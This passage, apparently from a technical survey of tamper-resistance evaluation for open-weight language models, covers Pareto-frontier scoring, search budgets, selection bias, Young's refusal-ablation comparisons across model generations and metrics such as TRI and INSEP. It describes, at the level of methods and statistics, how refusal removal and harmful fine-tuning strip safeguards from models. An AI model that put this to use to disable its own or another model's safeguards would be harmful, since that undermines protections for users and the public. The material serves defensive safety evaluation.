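The other design gives the optimiser both scores and sets no cap in advance. More harm and less capability loss both count as better, since the comparison takes the attacker's point of view. One trial dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Two trials with different scores are incomparable if neither dominates the other. The frontier is the set of trials that no other trial dominates.

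Take five invented trials:

| Trial | Harm score | Capability loss | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1% | Yes |
| B | 0.55 | 4% | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 6% | No, B dominates it |
| D | 0.80 | 9% | Yes |
| E | 0.90 | 25% | Yes |

B is more harmful than C and reduces capability less, so no attacker who cares only about these two scores would choose C. None of the remaining options is better than another on both scores. D, for example, is more harmful than B but also reduces capability more.

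The evaluator can now read off the best result under any cap. A 10% cap selects D, because E loses too much capability. Caps of 5% and 8% both select B, which has a harm score of 0.55. The observed frontier is a staircase that rises only where there is a trial. Drawing a straight line from B to D would be wrong because it would give a higher score at 8% than any trial achieved under that cap.

TPE needs a ranking to split its trials, and incomparable trials have no obvious order. In *Multiobjective Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, Ozaki, Tanigaki and colleagues (2022) rank the trials in layers. Trials on the frontier get rank 1. With those set aside, the frontier of the remaining trials gets rank 2, and so on. In the example, A, B, D and E have rank 1 and C has rank 2. TPE fills the better group with whole ranks in order until one no longer fits. From that rank, it takes a subset spread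 across the trade-off, so that the search does not concentrate on one end.

Each search in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* ran 100 trials, the first 30 of them random, and minimised the keyword refusal count and first-token KL divergence together. After each search, Young selected the trial with the fewest refusals among those with a divergence of 0.1 or less, breaking ties by lower divergence. If no trial had met the limit, the rule would have selected nothing.

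Young also recorded whether the cap was "binding" in each search, meaning that some trial above it had fewer refusals than the selected one. In the invented example, a 10% cap is binding because E is more harmful than D. A 30% cap would not be binding, because E qualifies and is the most harmful trial. When a cap is not binding, relaxing it would not change the selection, so only new trials could produce a better result.

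A two-objective search gives an evaluator results for many caps, and Young repeated the selection at caps of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 without running new trials. However, the search also uses some trials on the ends of the frontier, such as edits so gentle that they barely affect refusal. A search with a built-in cap concentrates on the trade-off the evaluator cares about but provides less information about other caps. Maximising harm alone and filtering afterwards makes sense mainly when harmful settings usually leave the model intact.

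### Why the frontier is a one-sided bound

F(c) is the highest harm score among the trials so far whose capability loss is at most c. If every measurement is exact, running another trial can raise F(c) but never lower it, because the earlier trials still count.

Suppose a sixth trial has a harm score of 0.70 and a loss of 3%. B drops off the frontier because the new trial dominates it, which is the only way a point can leave. The best result under a 5% cap rises from 0.55 to 0.70, while the best result under a 10% cap stays at 0.80.

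If F*(c) is the best result that any settings in X could achieve, then F(c) ≤ F*(c) however long the search runs. A tampering search therefore gives a lower bound on the attacker's best result. Finding D proves that an attacker can reach at least 0.80 under a 10% cap, but the limit could be higher even if the search finds nothing better. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines a similar gap between the selected settings and the best in the whole search space, and notes that it is generally impractical to compute.

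An evaluator can calculate how likely a random search was to miss a harmful setting. Suppose 5% of the settings it could draw would give a very harmful result under the cap. The chance that 40 trials include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If only 1% of settings are that harmful, the chance falls to 33%, and the evaluator would need about 300 trials to raise it to 95%. If 40 trials find no such setting, that is decent evidence against a large weak spot but poor evidence against a small one. TPE may well find small weak spots faster, but its later trials depend on its earlier ones, so this calculation applies only to its random start-up trials.

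The bound also applies only to the settings in X. An evaluator always fixes some choices to keep the search manageable, but a real attacker can change them. Hossain and colleagues tested two such choices, running 70 trials for each version of an attack. Letting the search choose among more training algorithms did not produce a stronger attack. Giving the attack many more harmful examples raised the best harm scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70 at similar capability. It would have been hard to predict which change would matter.

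For these reasons, Young calls the refusals left after 100 trials a "budget-bound" measure, meaning it applies only to a search of that size.

### Why the winning trial looks better than it is

Both the harm score and the exam score contain measurement error. The harm score depends on which requests the evaluator used and on the judge's mistakes, and the exam score depends on which questions were included. A trial can rank first because it is the best, because its measurement error was favourable, or both, so picking the highest score tends to select for favourable errors.

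In an extreme case, 40 trials all have a true harm score of 0.50, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will average about 0.61, or about 0.63 with 100 trials, even though none of the attacks is better than the others. This upward bias is usually smaller when the trials' true scores differ, because a clearly better attack scores highest without needing a favorable measurement error.

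The cap adds a second bias. A trial with a true capability loss of 11% will sometimes be measured at 9% and pass. If it is also very harmful, it may become the reported worst case. In the invented example, an evaluator should want a more precise measurement of D's loss before relying on that result, because 9% is close to the cap.

Noise also weakens the bound. The true frontier is at least as high as the true results of the trials, but it can be lower than their measured results. An evaluator who reports the winning score straight from the search may therefore overstate what the attacker can do. A search too short to find the best attack lowers the score, but the two errors may not cancel out.

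Schneider and colleagues studied how often noisy selection goes wrong in ordinary machine learning, rather than in tampering searches. They reanalysed several large collections of tuning runs, focusing on runs that had found a real improvement at some point. In about 60% of these, the final choice did as well on separate test data as any settings that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the first or default settings. The frequency varied a lot between collections, but the result shows that noise can make a search select the wrong trial, as well as exaggerate the score of the right one.

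To correct for this bias, researchers can measure the selected model again with requests and questions that the search never used. Young selected models with 100 harmful prompts, then tested them on another set of 972. A few prompts appeared in both sets, and Young also reported results without them. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues' worst-case score comes from the search itself. The bias is unlikely to explain a jump from frequent refusal to near-total compliance, but it could matter when two defences' scores differ by a few hundredths.

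Retesting the same modified model is different from rerunning the attack with a new random seed. If an attack succeeded because of a lucky training run, the resulting model is still dangerous, and the attacker can keep it. To estimate the worst case, an evaluator should therefore save the winning model and test that copy on new prompts, to check that its result wasn't just a lucky measurement, which would be of no use to an attacker. Repeating the attack with other seeds measures how reliably an attacker could get the same result.

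## How far a result depends on seeds, budgets, prompts and attack type

People who commission a tampering test often want to compare models, for example to learn whether a new model resists attack better than the one it replaces. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, by Richard Young, made that comparison for refusal ablation. The developer of a recent kind of edit had reported that the standard method removes refusal easily from older models but often fails on the latest ones, and Young tested this independently. The answer changed with the models, edit, seed, prompts and budget, and the study quantifies the effect of each.

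### Five pairs of models

Young used five pairs of open models, each with an earlier and a later release from the same developer. Two pairs were from the Qwen family, and one each was from the Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. The later model came out 9 to 23 months after the earlier one. The models in four of the pairs have between 22 and 32 billion parameters. In the second Qwen pair, the older model has 7 billion and the newer one has 4 billion.

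Four of the edits are direction-based. They estimate a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and remove it from the weights. The fifth is optimisation-based and adjusts the weights to fit a numerical objective, without assuming that refusal lies along any particular direction. Young applied the optimisation-based edit and three of the direction-based edits to every model, and the fourth direction-based edit only to the small pair, which makes 42 edited models.

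After each 100-trial search under the divergence cap of 0.1, WildGuard counted the selected model's refusals on the 972 harmful prompts held out for testing. The newer model in a pair counted as harder to tamper with if it still refused more prompts than the older one after editing. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's for each pair, in percentage points.

| Pair | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
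|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, large | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen, small | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Young predicted that the newer model would refuse more after every edit, but none of the four larger pairs fitted that prediction. The newer model refused between 1 point less and 37 points more after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after the optimisation-based edit. Across the four larger pairs, it refused 12.8 points more on average after direction-based edits, but the 95% interval (−13.9 to +39.5) is too wide to show whether the average change is an increase.

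Some of the gaps in refusal rates existed before anyone edited the models. The newer large Qwen model originally refused 89.9% of the prompts, and its predecessor refused 76.8%. Direction-based edits left a gap of about the same size, so the newer model may have ended with more refusals because it started with more. In Mistral Small, the edits eliminated an initial gap of 17.9 points.

Subtracting the initial gap is only a rough correction, because two models that both end near 0% refusal can't differ by much. Young therefore also measured the share of initially refused prompts that each model still refused after editing. With direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 points higher for the newer OLMo model than for the older one. The difference was +13.5 points in the small Qwen pair and between −6.6 and +6.0 points in the other three pairs. Only the OLMo difference was clearly larger than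 the variation between repeated searches.

### One pair or one edit can mislead

The OLMo result is the best evidence that a newer model can be harder to edit. Before editing, the two models refused almost equally often (83.2% and 84.1%), and all three direction-based edits left more refusal on the newer one. One left a refusal rate of 3.6% on the older model and 65.0% on the newer. But the optimisation-based edit left slightly less refusal on the newer model (10.8%) than on the older one (13.3%).

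An evaluator would report a large improvement in safety after trying only direction-based edits, but none after trying only the optimisation-based edit. The second result would be more useful to the developer, since an attacker can choose the edit that works. An evaluator who tested only the Mistral Small pair would find no improvement with either class of edit.

It is unclear why direction-based edits did so badly on the newer OLMo model. Both OLMo models rescale the output of each layer after the point where the edit acts, so part of the removed direction can get through. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusal fell by 3.1 points on the older model and 7.5 on the newer, which still left a gap of 57 points. Other researchers have found that training a small OLMo model on more varied refusals makes direction-based edits less effective, but Young did not test whether this explains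 the result. The two releases also differ in training data and parts of their design, so the comparison cannot show that better safety training caused the difference.

The contrast is even sharper for Gemma-4-31B, the newer Gemma model. It refused 89.3% of the prompts before any edit, 90.1% after one direction-based edit, and 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit. The search for the direction-based edit had found nothing useful, because in every trial with a divergence below 3, thirty times the cap, the model still refused at least 98 of the 100 prompts used in the search. Someone who ran only that edit could have reported that the model was almost immune to refusal ablation.

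### Running the same search again

Young repeated all ten searches on the small Qwen pair with a second seed to see how much chance in the search affects the results. The share of prompts refused changed significantly in all ten cases, by a median of 9.4 percentage points and a maximum of 25.2.

One apparent finding disappeared when the search was repeated with a second seed. With the first seed, the optimisation-based edit left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer model (95% interval 11.6 to 16.9). With the second, the difference was 0.0 (−1.2 to 1.2), though Young also had to process the newer model's prompts in smaller batches that time because of a memory shortage. Both intervals are narrow, and they are far apart. Like most published intervals, they account for the choice of prompts but not for the chance that another search would have selected a different model.

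Fine-tuning results also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same harmless data with five different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, though randomness in generating the answers may account for some of the difference. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which compares training recipes in a different field, reports that variance between training runs was about twice the variance from sampling test questions.

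Young's ten repeats give an estimate of that precision. If d is the difference between the second and first result for one model and edit, and n is the number of repeated searches, the standard deviation of a single result is

σ = √(Σd² / 2n)

The formula includes a 2 because each difference contains the variation of two runs. For n = 10, σ is 9.2 points (95% interval 6.4 to 16.1).

Suppose an evaluator runs one search on each of two models and finds that they differ by 15 points. Both results vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is

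√(9.2² + 9.2²) ≈ 13 points

A difference of 15 points is only about 1.2 standard deviations. If the two models were equally resistant and the variation were normally distributed, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. Young uses two standard deviations, or about 26 points, as a rough threshold for treating a difference as more than seed noise. Only five of the 16 comparisons on the larger pairs passed it, and one of those, a fall of 26.0 points in Gemma, passed by a tenth of a point.

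Repeating the searches reduces the uncertainty slowly. With three runs on each model, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls from 13 points to 13/√3, or 7.5, so a gap of 15 points is two standard deviations. But if the true difference were 15 points, three runs on each model would produce a gap at least that large only about half the time.

These calculations depend on an estimate from two small models, which Young applied to much larger ones. Leaving out the three repeats that used smaller batches lowers σ to 7.2 points. The variation may also depend on how often a model refuses, since a rate near 0% or 100% can vary less. To allow for this, Young tried a second formula, σ = 0.83 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of prompts refused. It gives about 21 points when a model refuses half the prompts and half a point when it refuses 0.6%. The difference between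 rates of 40% and 55% then has a standard deviation of about 29 points, so a 15-point gap there would mean very little. The ten repeats fit both formulas about equally well. Of the 16 comparisons, only the OLMo difference of 61.4 points passes the threshold under the second formula.

Averaging over seeds is the right way to compare two models, but the best run matters more for judging the worst case. After one direction-based edit, the older small Qwen model still refused 55 of the 100 search prompts with the first seed and 20 with the second, and the second result is the better guide to what an attacker could do.

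The choice of edit mattered more than the seed. Across the repeated searches, differences between edits accounted for 94% of the variance in refusal on the older small model and 88% on the newer one. An evaluator with time for only one more search would therefore probably learn more from trying another kind of edit than from repeating one with a new seed.

Results can also shift after the search has finished. Young rebuilt each selected model from its saved settings before the final test. Four of the optimisation-based edits were rebuilt on different hardware from the search, and their refusal counts changed by 5 to 9 out of 100. The counts for four others, rebuilt on the original hardware, changed by at most 2. The Gemma model that refused only 0.6% of prompts was one of the first four, and its divergence after rebuilding was 0.107, slightly over the cap. The held-out refusal figures are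 still valid for the rebuilt models because Young measured them on those models. But an evaluator who reports the search's own scores for a rebuilt model could be describing a slightly different model.

### Where the prompts came from

Of the 972 held-out prompts, 772 came from four public test sets. The other 200 were requests for malicious code that Young had compiled from public collections. In the Gemma pair, direction-based edits left 49.3 points more refusal on the newer model for the code requests and 6.8 points less for the public sets. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

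(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ +4.7 points

Whether this result is an increase or a decrease depends on the mix of prompts. The same models would have shown a decrease if code requests had made up less than about 12% of the test. The OLMo increase is more robust because it appeared in both groups of prompts (45.2 points on the public sets and 4.8 on the code requests).

Neither group is clearly the better test. The public sets came out before any of the ten models, so developers could have trained later models on those prompts or similar ones, which would raise refusal without making it harder to remove. In the larger pairs, 15 of the 32 edited models refused none of the code requests, so those requests could not show differences in resistance among those 15. Reporting each source separately lets readers give more weight to the kind of misuse that worries them.

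Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, encountered the same problem with fine-tuning. They trained four open models on harmless data and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts from four benchmarks. Their conclusions about how fine-tuning affected safety could change with the benchmark and the judge. The choice of outcome can matter too. When Young had a judge count harmful answers instead of refusals, every edit worked less well on the newer large Qwen model than on the older one. This matched the original prediction, whereas the refusal results for the same two models had not.

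### How tight the budget was

The cap on divergence can change how resistant a model looks. The optimisation-based edit of the large Qwen models is a striking example. These are the fewest refusals, out of the 100 prompts used in the search, that any trial achieved under each cap:

| Cap on first-token KL divergence | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 21 |

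The edit seems to barely affect the newer model under the tightest cap. Under the loosest cap, it removes most of the model's refusals, though the model still refuses more than its predecessor.

The cap also affected whether the optimisation-based edit or the direction-based edits lost more of their effect on newer models. In Young's comparison, the result reversed as the cap changed in three of the four larger pairs. In Gemma, for example, the optimisation-based edit lost more than the direction-based edits at a cap of 0.05 and less at 0.2.

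The evidence for these reversals is weak because it consists of keyword counts on the prompts that guided the search. Young ran the full test only on models selected at a cap of 0.1. At that cap, the keyword counts and the judge disagreed in three of the four larger pairs about whether the optimisation-based edit left more refusal on the newer model. The reversals are a good reason to test models selected at several caps, but they don't show which class of edit works better at each cap.

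The number of trials also matters. Of the 42 searches, 34 had found their final result by trial 75, but the other eight improved after that, by 1 to 14 refusals out of 100. Nobody knows how many would have improved again after trial 100. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), 20 randomly chosen settings, about a fifth of the full search, achieved on average 60% of the full search's success rate. A small search can therefore show that a model is vulnerable but understate how vulnerable it is.

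Young's searches missed some edits that reduce refusals further, as models edited and published by other people show. The study tested eight of these models, based on five of the same original models, and four refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. For the newer large Qwen model, the published edit had a refusal rate of 1.4%, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. For the newer OLMo model, which had looked very resistant to direction-based edits, the rates were 0.7% and 10.8%. The whole answers of these four models had moved further from the originals than those of Young's best edits, but their average capability scores had changed by less than one point, which is too little to bother most attackers.

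Refusal can therefore fall below the level left by one of these searches. The public models also weaken one of the five comparisons that had passed the 26-point threshold. An optimisation-based edit of the newer large Qwen model, made outside the study, left 26.4% refusal, compared with 40.4% in the study. With the lower figure, the increase from the older model to the newer one shrinks from 34 points to about 20, which is below the threshold.

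### A minimum audit and what it costs

Young acknowledges weaknesses in the study. Only the ten searches on the small pair had a second seed, so all 32 results for the larger models come from single runs. Young also did not preregister the study (commit to its hypotheses and analyses before collecting data). The hypotheses came after pilot runs, and the analyses of prompt source and divergence caps came after the main results. Those later analyses mostly weakened the case for a difference between generations, so there is little sign that Young went looking for a positive result, but their exact figures still need replication.

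Young proposes a minimum protocol for future audits of refusal ablation:

- Use at least one direction-based edit and one optimisation-based edit.
- Run at least two seeds for each model and edit.
- Test on new prompts from more than one source, and score the responses with at least two automatic judges.
- Report results at more than one divergence cap.
- Measure capability, and measure divergence over whole answers.
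- Have people label a sample of the responses, mostly ones on which the automatic measures disagree.

The searches take a modest amount of computing time. On one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, a 100-trial search on one of the larger models took a median of 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimisation-based one. Auditing a pair of models with one edit of each class and two seeds takes eight searches, or about 6.6 hours. Testing the eight edited models and the two originals would add about four hours, since evaluation jobs in the study averaged a little over 20 minutes each. These figures exclude human labelling. With searches this short, running each one only once is hard to justify for a model that took months to train.

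Two seeds is still a low minimum. By the earlier arithmetic, if each model is run twice and the results are averaged, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 9 points. A single edit could therefore reliably separate them only if they differed by about 18 points or more. Detecting smaller improvements would require more runs.

The protocol also leaves several ways of using and attacking a model untested. Young recorded one response per prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and switched off the reasoning some models do before answering. People who download a model can change both settings. Young cites an experiment on 11 open models in which changing only how each token is picked raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to more than 95%. Young also used only English prompts and tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts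 design, in which only part of the network is active for each token.

Most importantly, this kind of audit does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which an attacker with the weights can also use. Passing every step of this protocol would support a claim that a model resists refusal ablation within the tested budgets, but the model might still lose its refusals after a short fine-tuning run.

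## Turning the frontier into a tamper-resistance score

If one model's frontier lies below another's everywhere, the first model is more resistant under any cap, at least as far as the searches went. But frontiers often cross, and people who compare many models usually want one number for each. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which can rank the same models differently.

### Worst harm and average harm under a cap

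The simplest scores use the frontier at a single cap. Let F_a(c) be the highest harm score that attack a reached in any trial with a capability loss of at most c. For a list of n attacks,

worst harm = the largest of F_1(c), …, F_n(c)

average harm = (F_1(c) + … + F_n(c)) / n

Hossain and colleagues report worst harm and average harm in TamperBench, with c set at 10%. They average the malicious attacks separately from fine-tuning on harmless data. Worst harm describes an attacker who tries every attack on the list and keeps the best result, while average harm describes one who picks an attack at random. Hossain and colleagues also treat the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need to do.

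Suppose four attacks on one model reach harm scores of 0.88, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and all four reach 0.60 on another. The first model has the lower average harm (0.47) but the higher worst harm (0.88). Anyone with the weights can try all four attacks, so worst harm is the better guide to a release decision.

The average can also fall when a model has become no harder to attack. If the evaluator adds a fifth attack that reaches only 0.05 on the first model, that model's average falls to 0.39. Adding an attack can never lower the worst harm, but the worst harm does not distinguish a model with one weakness from a model that fails against every attack, and a developer trying to improve a defence needs to know which it is.

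### Two frontiers that cross

Both scores depend on the cap. Take two invented models, X and Y, and the highest harm that a search found at each level of capability loss:

| Capability loss of at most | 2% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model Y | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

At a 10% cap, X looks safer than Y, with a harm score of 0.50 against 0.60. Raising the cap to 12% reverses the ranking, because X's score rises to 0.90 while Y's stays at 0.60. An evaluator who published only the 10% result would miss that an attacker can nearly double the harm from X by giving up two more percentage points of capability.

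One way to avoid choosing a single cap is to measure the area under the frontier up to some limit C:

area(C) = ∫ F(c) dc, from c = 0 to C

Here F(c) is the highest harm from any attack on the list. The frontier is a staircase, so the area is the sum of each step's width times its height. With C at 20%, and harm counted as zero below a loss of 2%, the areas are

X: 8 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.90 = 10.6

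Y: 8 × 0.45 + 10 × 0.60 = 9.6

A smaller area means a more resistant model, so Y now comes out ahead. Its trial at 20% adds nothing, because the range ends there. (In a real test, the unmodified model is itself a trial with no capability loss, so the staircase would start at its original harm score instead of zero.)

Dividing the areas by 20 gives average heights of 0.53 for X and 0.48 for Y. These are the expected harm scores for an attacker whose tolerance for lost capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. An evaluator who thinks most attackers want a nearly intact model can weight small losses more heavily. A score at a single cap puts all the weight on one level of loss, which assumes that every attacker tolerates exactly that much. Using the area therefore replaces the choice of a cap with an assumption about how much loss different attackers would accept.

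The limit C matters for the same reason. X has the smaller area for any limit below about 16.7%, and Y for any limit above it. Mathematicians who compare such trade-offs call the area the hypervolume and measure it from a reference point, which here is the corner with zero harm and a loss of C. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which changing the reference point reverses the ranking of two sets of solutions, whose hypervolumes are 44 and 40 with one point, and 48 and 49 with another.

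Existing conventions for choosing the reference point do not solve this problem. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes one that pools the results of all the methods, finds their joint frontier, and sets the limit beyond the frontier's worst value by a tenth of the frontier's range. The joint frontier of X and Y runs from a loss of 2% to one of 12%, so the limit would be 13%. X would then have a smaller area than Y (4.3 against 5.4), the reverse of the result at 20%. Because this limit depends on the data, adding a third model to the comparison could also swap the order of the first two. Evaluators should instead fix the limit before the search, based on how much loss an attacker would plausibly accept.

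Area is more than an arbitrary summary because it is monotonic. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) notes this property of hypervolume, which means that a frontier at least as good for the attacker everywhere never gets a smaller area. If F is lower for X than for Y at every cap, X has the smaller area whatever the limit or weights. Those choices can change the order of X and Y only when their frontiers cross, and the two staircases show whether they do.

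### Scoring a whole fine-tuning run

*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead follows a model through one fine-tuning attack and adds up its performance along the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. Measuring only the start and end would miss this difference.

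At each step t, they multiply a safety score by a capability score to get the tamper resistance score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on the biology part of WMDP, the exam of hazardous knowledge. Capability is its average accuracy on three general exams. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, sums this product over a run of T steps:

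TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

A higher TRI is meant to indicate a more resistant model. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two scores before summing because a model could otherwise do well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Their published values must have been divided by T, since they all lie between 0 and 1, while a sum over 500 steps could reach 500.

They tested eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences: latent adversarial training (LAT), representation rerouting (RR) and TAR. They fine-tuned each model for 500 steps on each of four kinds of attack data and gave it the 100-question exams every 100 steps. They used the same training settings for every model and did no search.

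| Rank | Model | Added defence | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

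The model with TAR came last because its capability had collapsed. Averaged over the run, it scored 0.917 for safety and only 0.144 for capability. The paper gives the model's TRI as 0.145 in the table and 0.161 in the text without explaining the difference, but the model ranks last with either figure.

The TAR model's safety score of 0.917 means that it got only about 8% of the WMDP questions right. The questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its hazardous knowledge and guessed would get about 25% right and score 0.75. The TAR model probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions, as a TAR model also did in TamperBench. Its low capability score, which is also worse than guessing, supports this explanation. The product of the two scores was still useful here, because a ranking by safety alone would have made a nearly unusable model look excellent.

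The middle of the ranking means much less. Dahlgren and Muhamed repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with a different batch size (the number of examples per training step), and its TRI changed by 0.022. They conclude that the rankings are robust, since the models' scores range from 0.145 to 0.358. That supports the difference between the top and the bottom, but the models in second to fifth place are all within 0.018 of each other. The Llama model with LAT beat the undefended one by only 0.005, and the comparison is also between a defended Llama 3 and an undefended Llama 3.1. With 100 questions per exam, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about 5 points, which alone could move a TRI by about 0.03. (All the models answered the same questions, which removes some of this error from comparisons between them.)

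The score can also mislead when comparing models of different ability. If an undefended model answers a fraction a of the questions correctly on both the hazardous exam and the general ones, its score is (1 − a) × a, which peaks at 0.25 when a is 0.5. A stronger model that gets 80% right scores 0.16, less than the 0.19 (0.75 × 0.25) that random guessing would earn. Eight of the eleven models had no special defence against tampering, so their TRIs may depend largely on how much biology they knew relative to everything else. The score makes more sense for comparing a defended model with the same model undefended.

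### Whether a fixed run measures the same thing

A TRI and a frontier both combine harm and capability, but they treat the attacked model's capability in opposite ways. Suppose an attack leaves one model with a safety score of 0.3 and a capability score of 0.7, and another with those scores reversed. Both have a TRS of 0.21, but the first is a capable, hazardous assistant and the second is broken. Under a capability-loss cap, the first would count as a successful attack, and the evaluator would probably discard the second.

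This matters most for defences that try to make a model useless once someone attacks it. *A Few Steps Further* classes three of fifteen recent defences as "self-destruction" methods. If such a defence worked perfectly, capability would collapse during the attack and the TRI would fall, even though the attacker had gained nothing. Dahlgren and Muhamed define tamper resistance to include keeping general abilities during fine-tuning, so their formula is consistent with their definition. Keeping those abilities is a reasonable goal when people fine-tune a model for harmless purposes. For malicious tampering, the important measures are how capable the defended model is before the attack and how little of that capability the attacker can keep.

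Summing over the run creates another difference. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recover temporarily during an attack. An attacker can save the model at several points and keep the best version, so the average over the run is a poor measure of what they end up with. A longer delay requires more compute from the attacker, but 500 steps of fine-tuning take little. The measurements taken during the run would still be valuable in a search, because each saved version has its own harm score and capability loss, and an evaluator could add them all to the frontier without more training.

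The largest gap is the lack of a search for the training recipe that works best against each model. With fixed settings, a low harm score may mean only that those settings suited the model badly. Dahlgren and Muhamed varied the attack data and the batch size, and the leading models stayed ahead across the four kinds of data, which is some reassurance. But the training recipe was still the same for every model.

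Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show how misleading this can be. They rescaled some of a model's weights in ways that cancel out, so the model gives exactly the same answers but learns at a different speed. For example, suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u × v. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both give an output of 1, so no test of the models' answers can tell them apart. But a small gradient step changes the output in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. With the same step size, the second model initially learns about twice as fast.

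Rosati and colleagues tried this on the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained. They fine-tuned each for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology, using three seeds. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on its training questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%, but rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. They then rescaled the unfiltered model to slow its learning, which increased the steps it needed to reach 60% accuracy from 125 to 225. The original filtered model needed 150. The ranking of the two models under a fixed attack could therefore go either way, depending on a rescaling that doesn't change their answers.

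This result undermines any ranking based on one fixed set of training settings, but filtering may still make a difference. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the original unfiltered one (54.0% against 60.0%), and a fair ranking would compare the fastest version of each model.

Searching over the training step size corrects some of this. In one of Rosati and colleagues' experiments, rescaling had exactly the same effect as changing the step size, so a search that included step size would have found the faster attack. In another, they trained a small language model to unlearn a task, and rescaling cut the time to relearn it from 280 steps to 25. The same range of step sizes was available with and without rescaling, so tuning the step size was not enough to close that gap. The comparison used one seed, but a difference that large is hard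 to put down to chance.

### Counting the damage done by the defence

A frontier leaves out the damage that the defence did before the attack. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, include it in their score. INSEP is a defence against refusal ablation, and they compared it with six others using

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the undefended model)

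Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Because the composite uses the smallest of the three, good results on two cannot make up for a bad result on the third. The last term is the fraction of general knowledge the model kept, and it cannot exceed 1. To get a high composite, a model needs to be safe after an attack, well-behaved and knowledgeable.

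The extra terms make a large difference for broken models. One version of a small Llama model defended with LAT had an almost perfect harm score of 0.003, but it refused 86% of harmless requests. Its composite score was 0.087.

Brugere and colleagues calculate the composite in two ways. With the average harm over five attacks, it measures what they call breadth, or how much of the range of attacks a defence covers. With the maximum harm, it measures exposure to an attacker who picks the best attack. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much this can matter. With LAT, the harm scores for the five attacks were 0.109, 0.608, 0.192, 0.862 and 0.002, which average 0.355. The lowest behaviour score was 0.833, and the model kept 99% of its MMLU score. The two composites are

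average: (1 − 0.355) × 0.833 × 0.99 = 0.53

maximum: (1 − 0.862) × 0.833 × 0.99 = 0.11

The same calculation for the undefended model gives 0.47 and 0.15. LAT therefore appears better than no defence under average harm but worse under maximum harm. Across all eight base models, LAT's composite score fell 58% from average to maximum harm, while INSEP's fell 7%. A large drop suggests that a defence has a specific weakness.

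A composite score can also mislead when read on its own. The undefended model had no added defence, but it scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, which might look like moderate resistance, because some of the attacks happened not to suit it. The score is also a poor guide to how useful the attacked model is, because the composite's behaviour and knowledge terms stay the same whichever attack the evaluator uses. Brugere and colleagues account for usefulness separately, by penalising damage to the model when they choose the settings for most of their attacks. A composite works well for comparing defences that a developer might ship, but an evaluator also needs to know the attacked models' capability to judge what an attacker gets.

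### The cost of reaching a threshold

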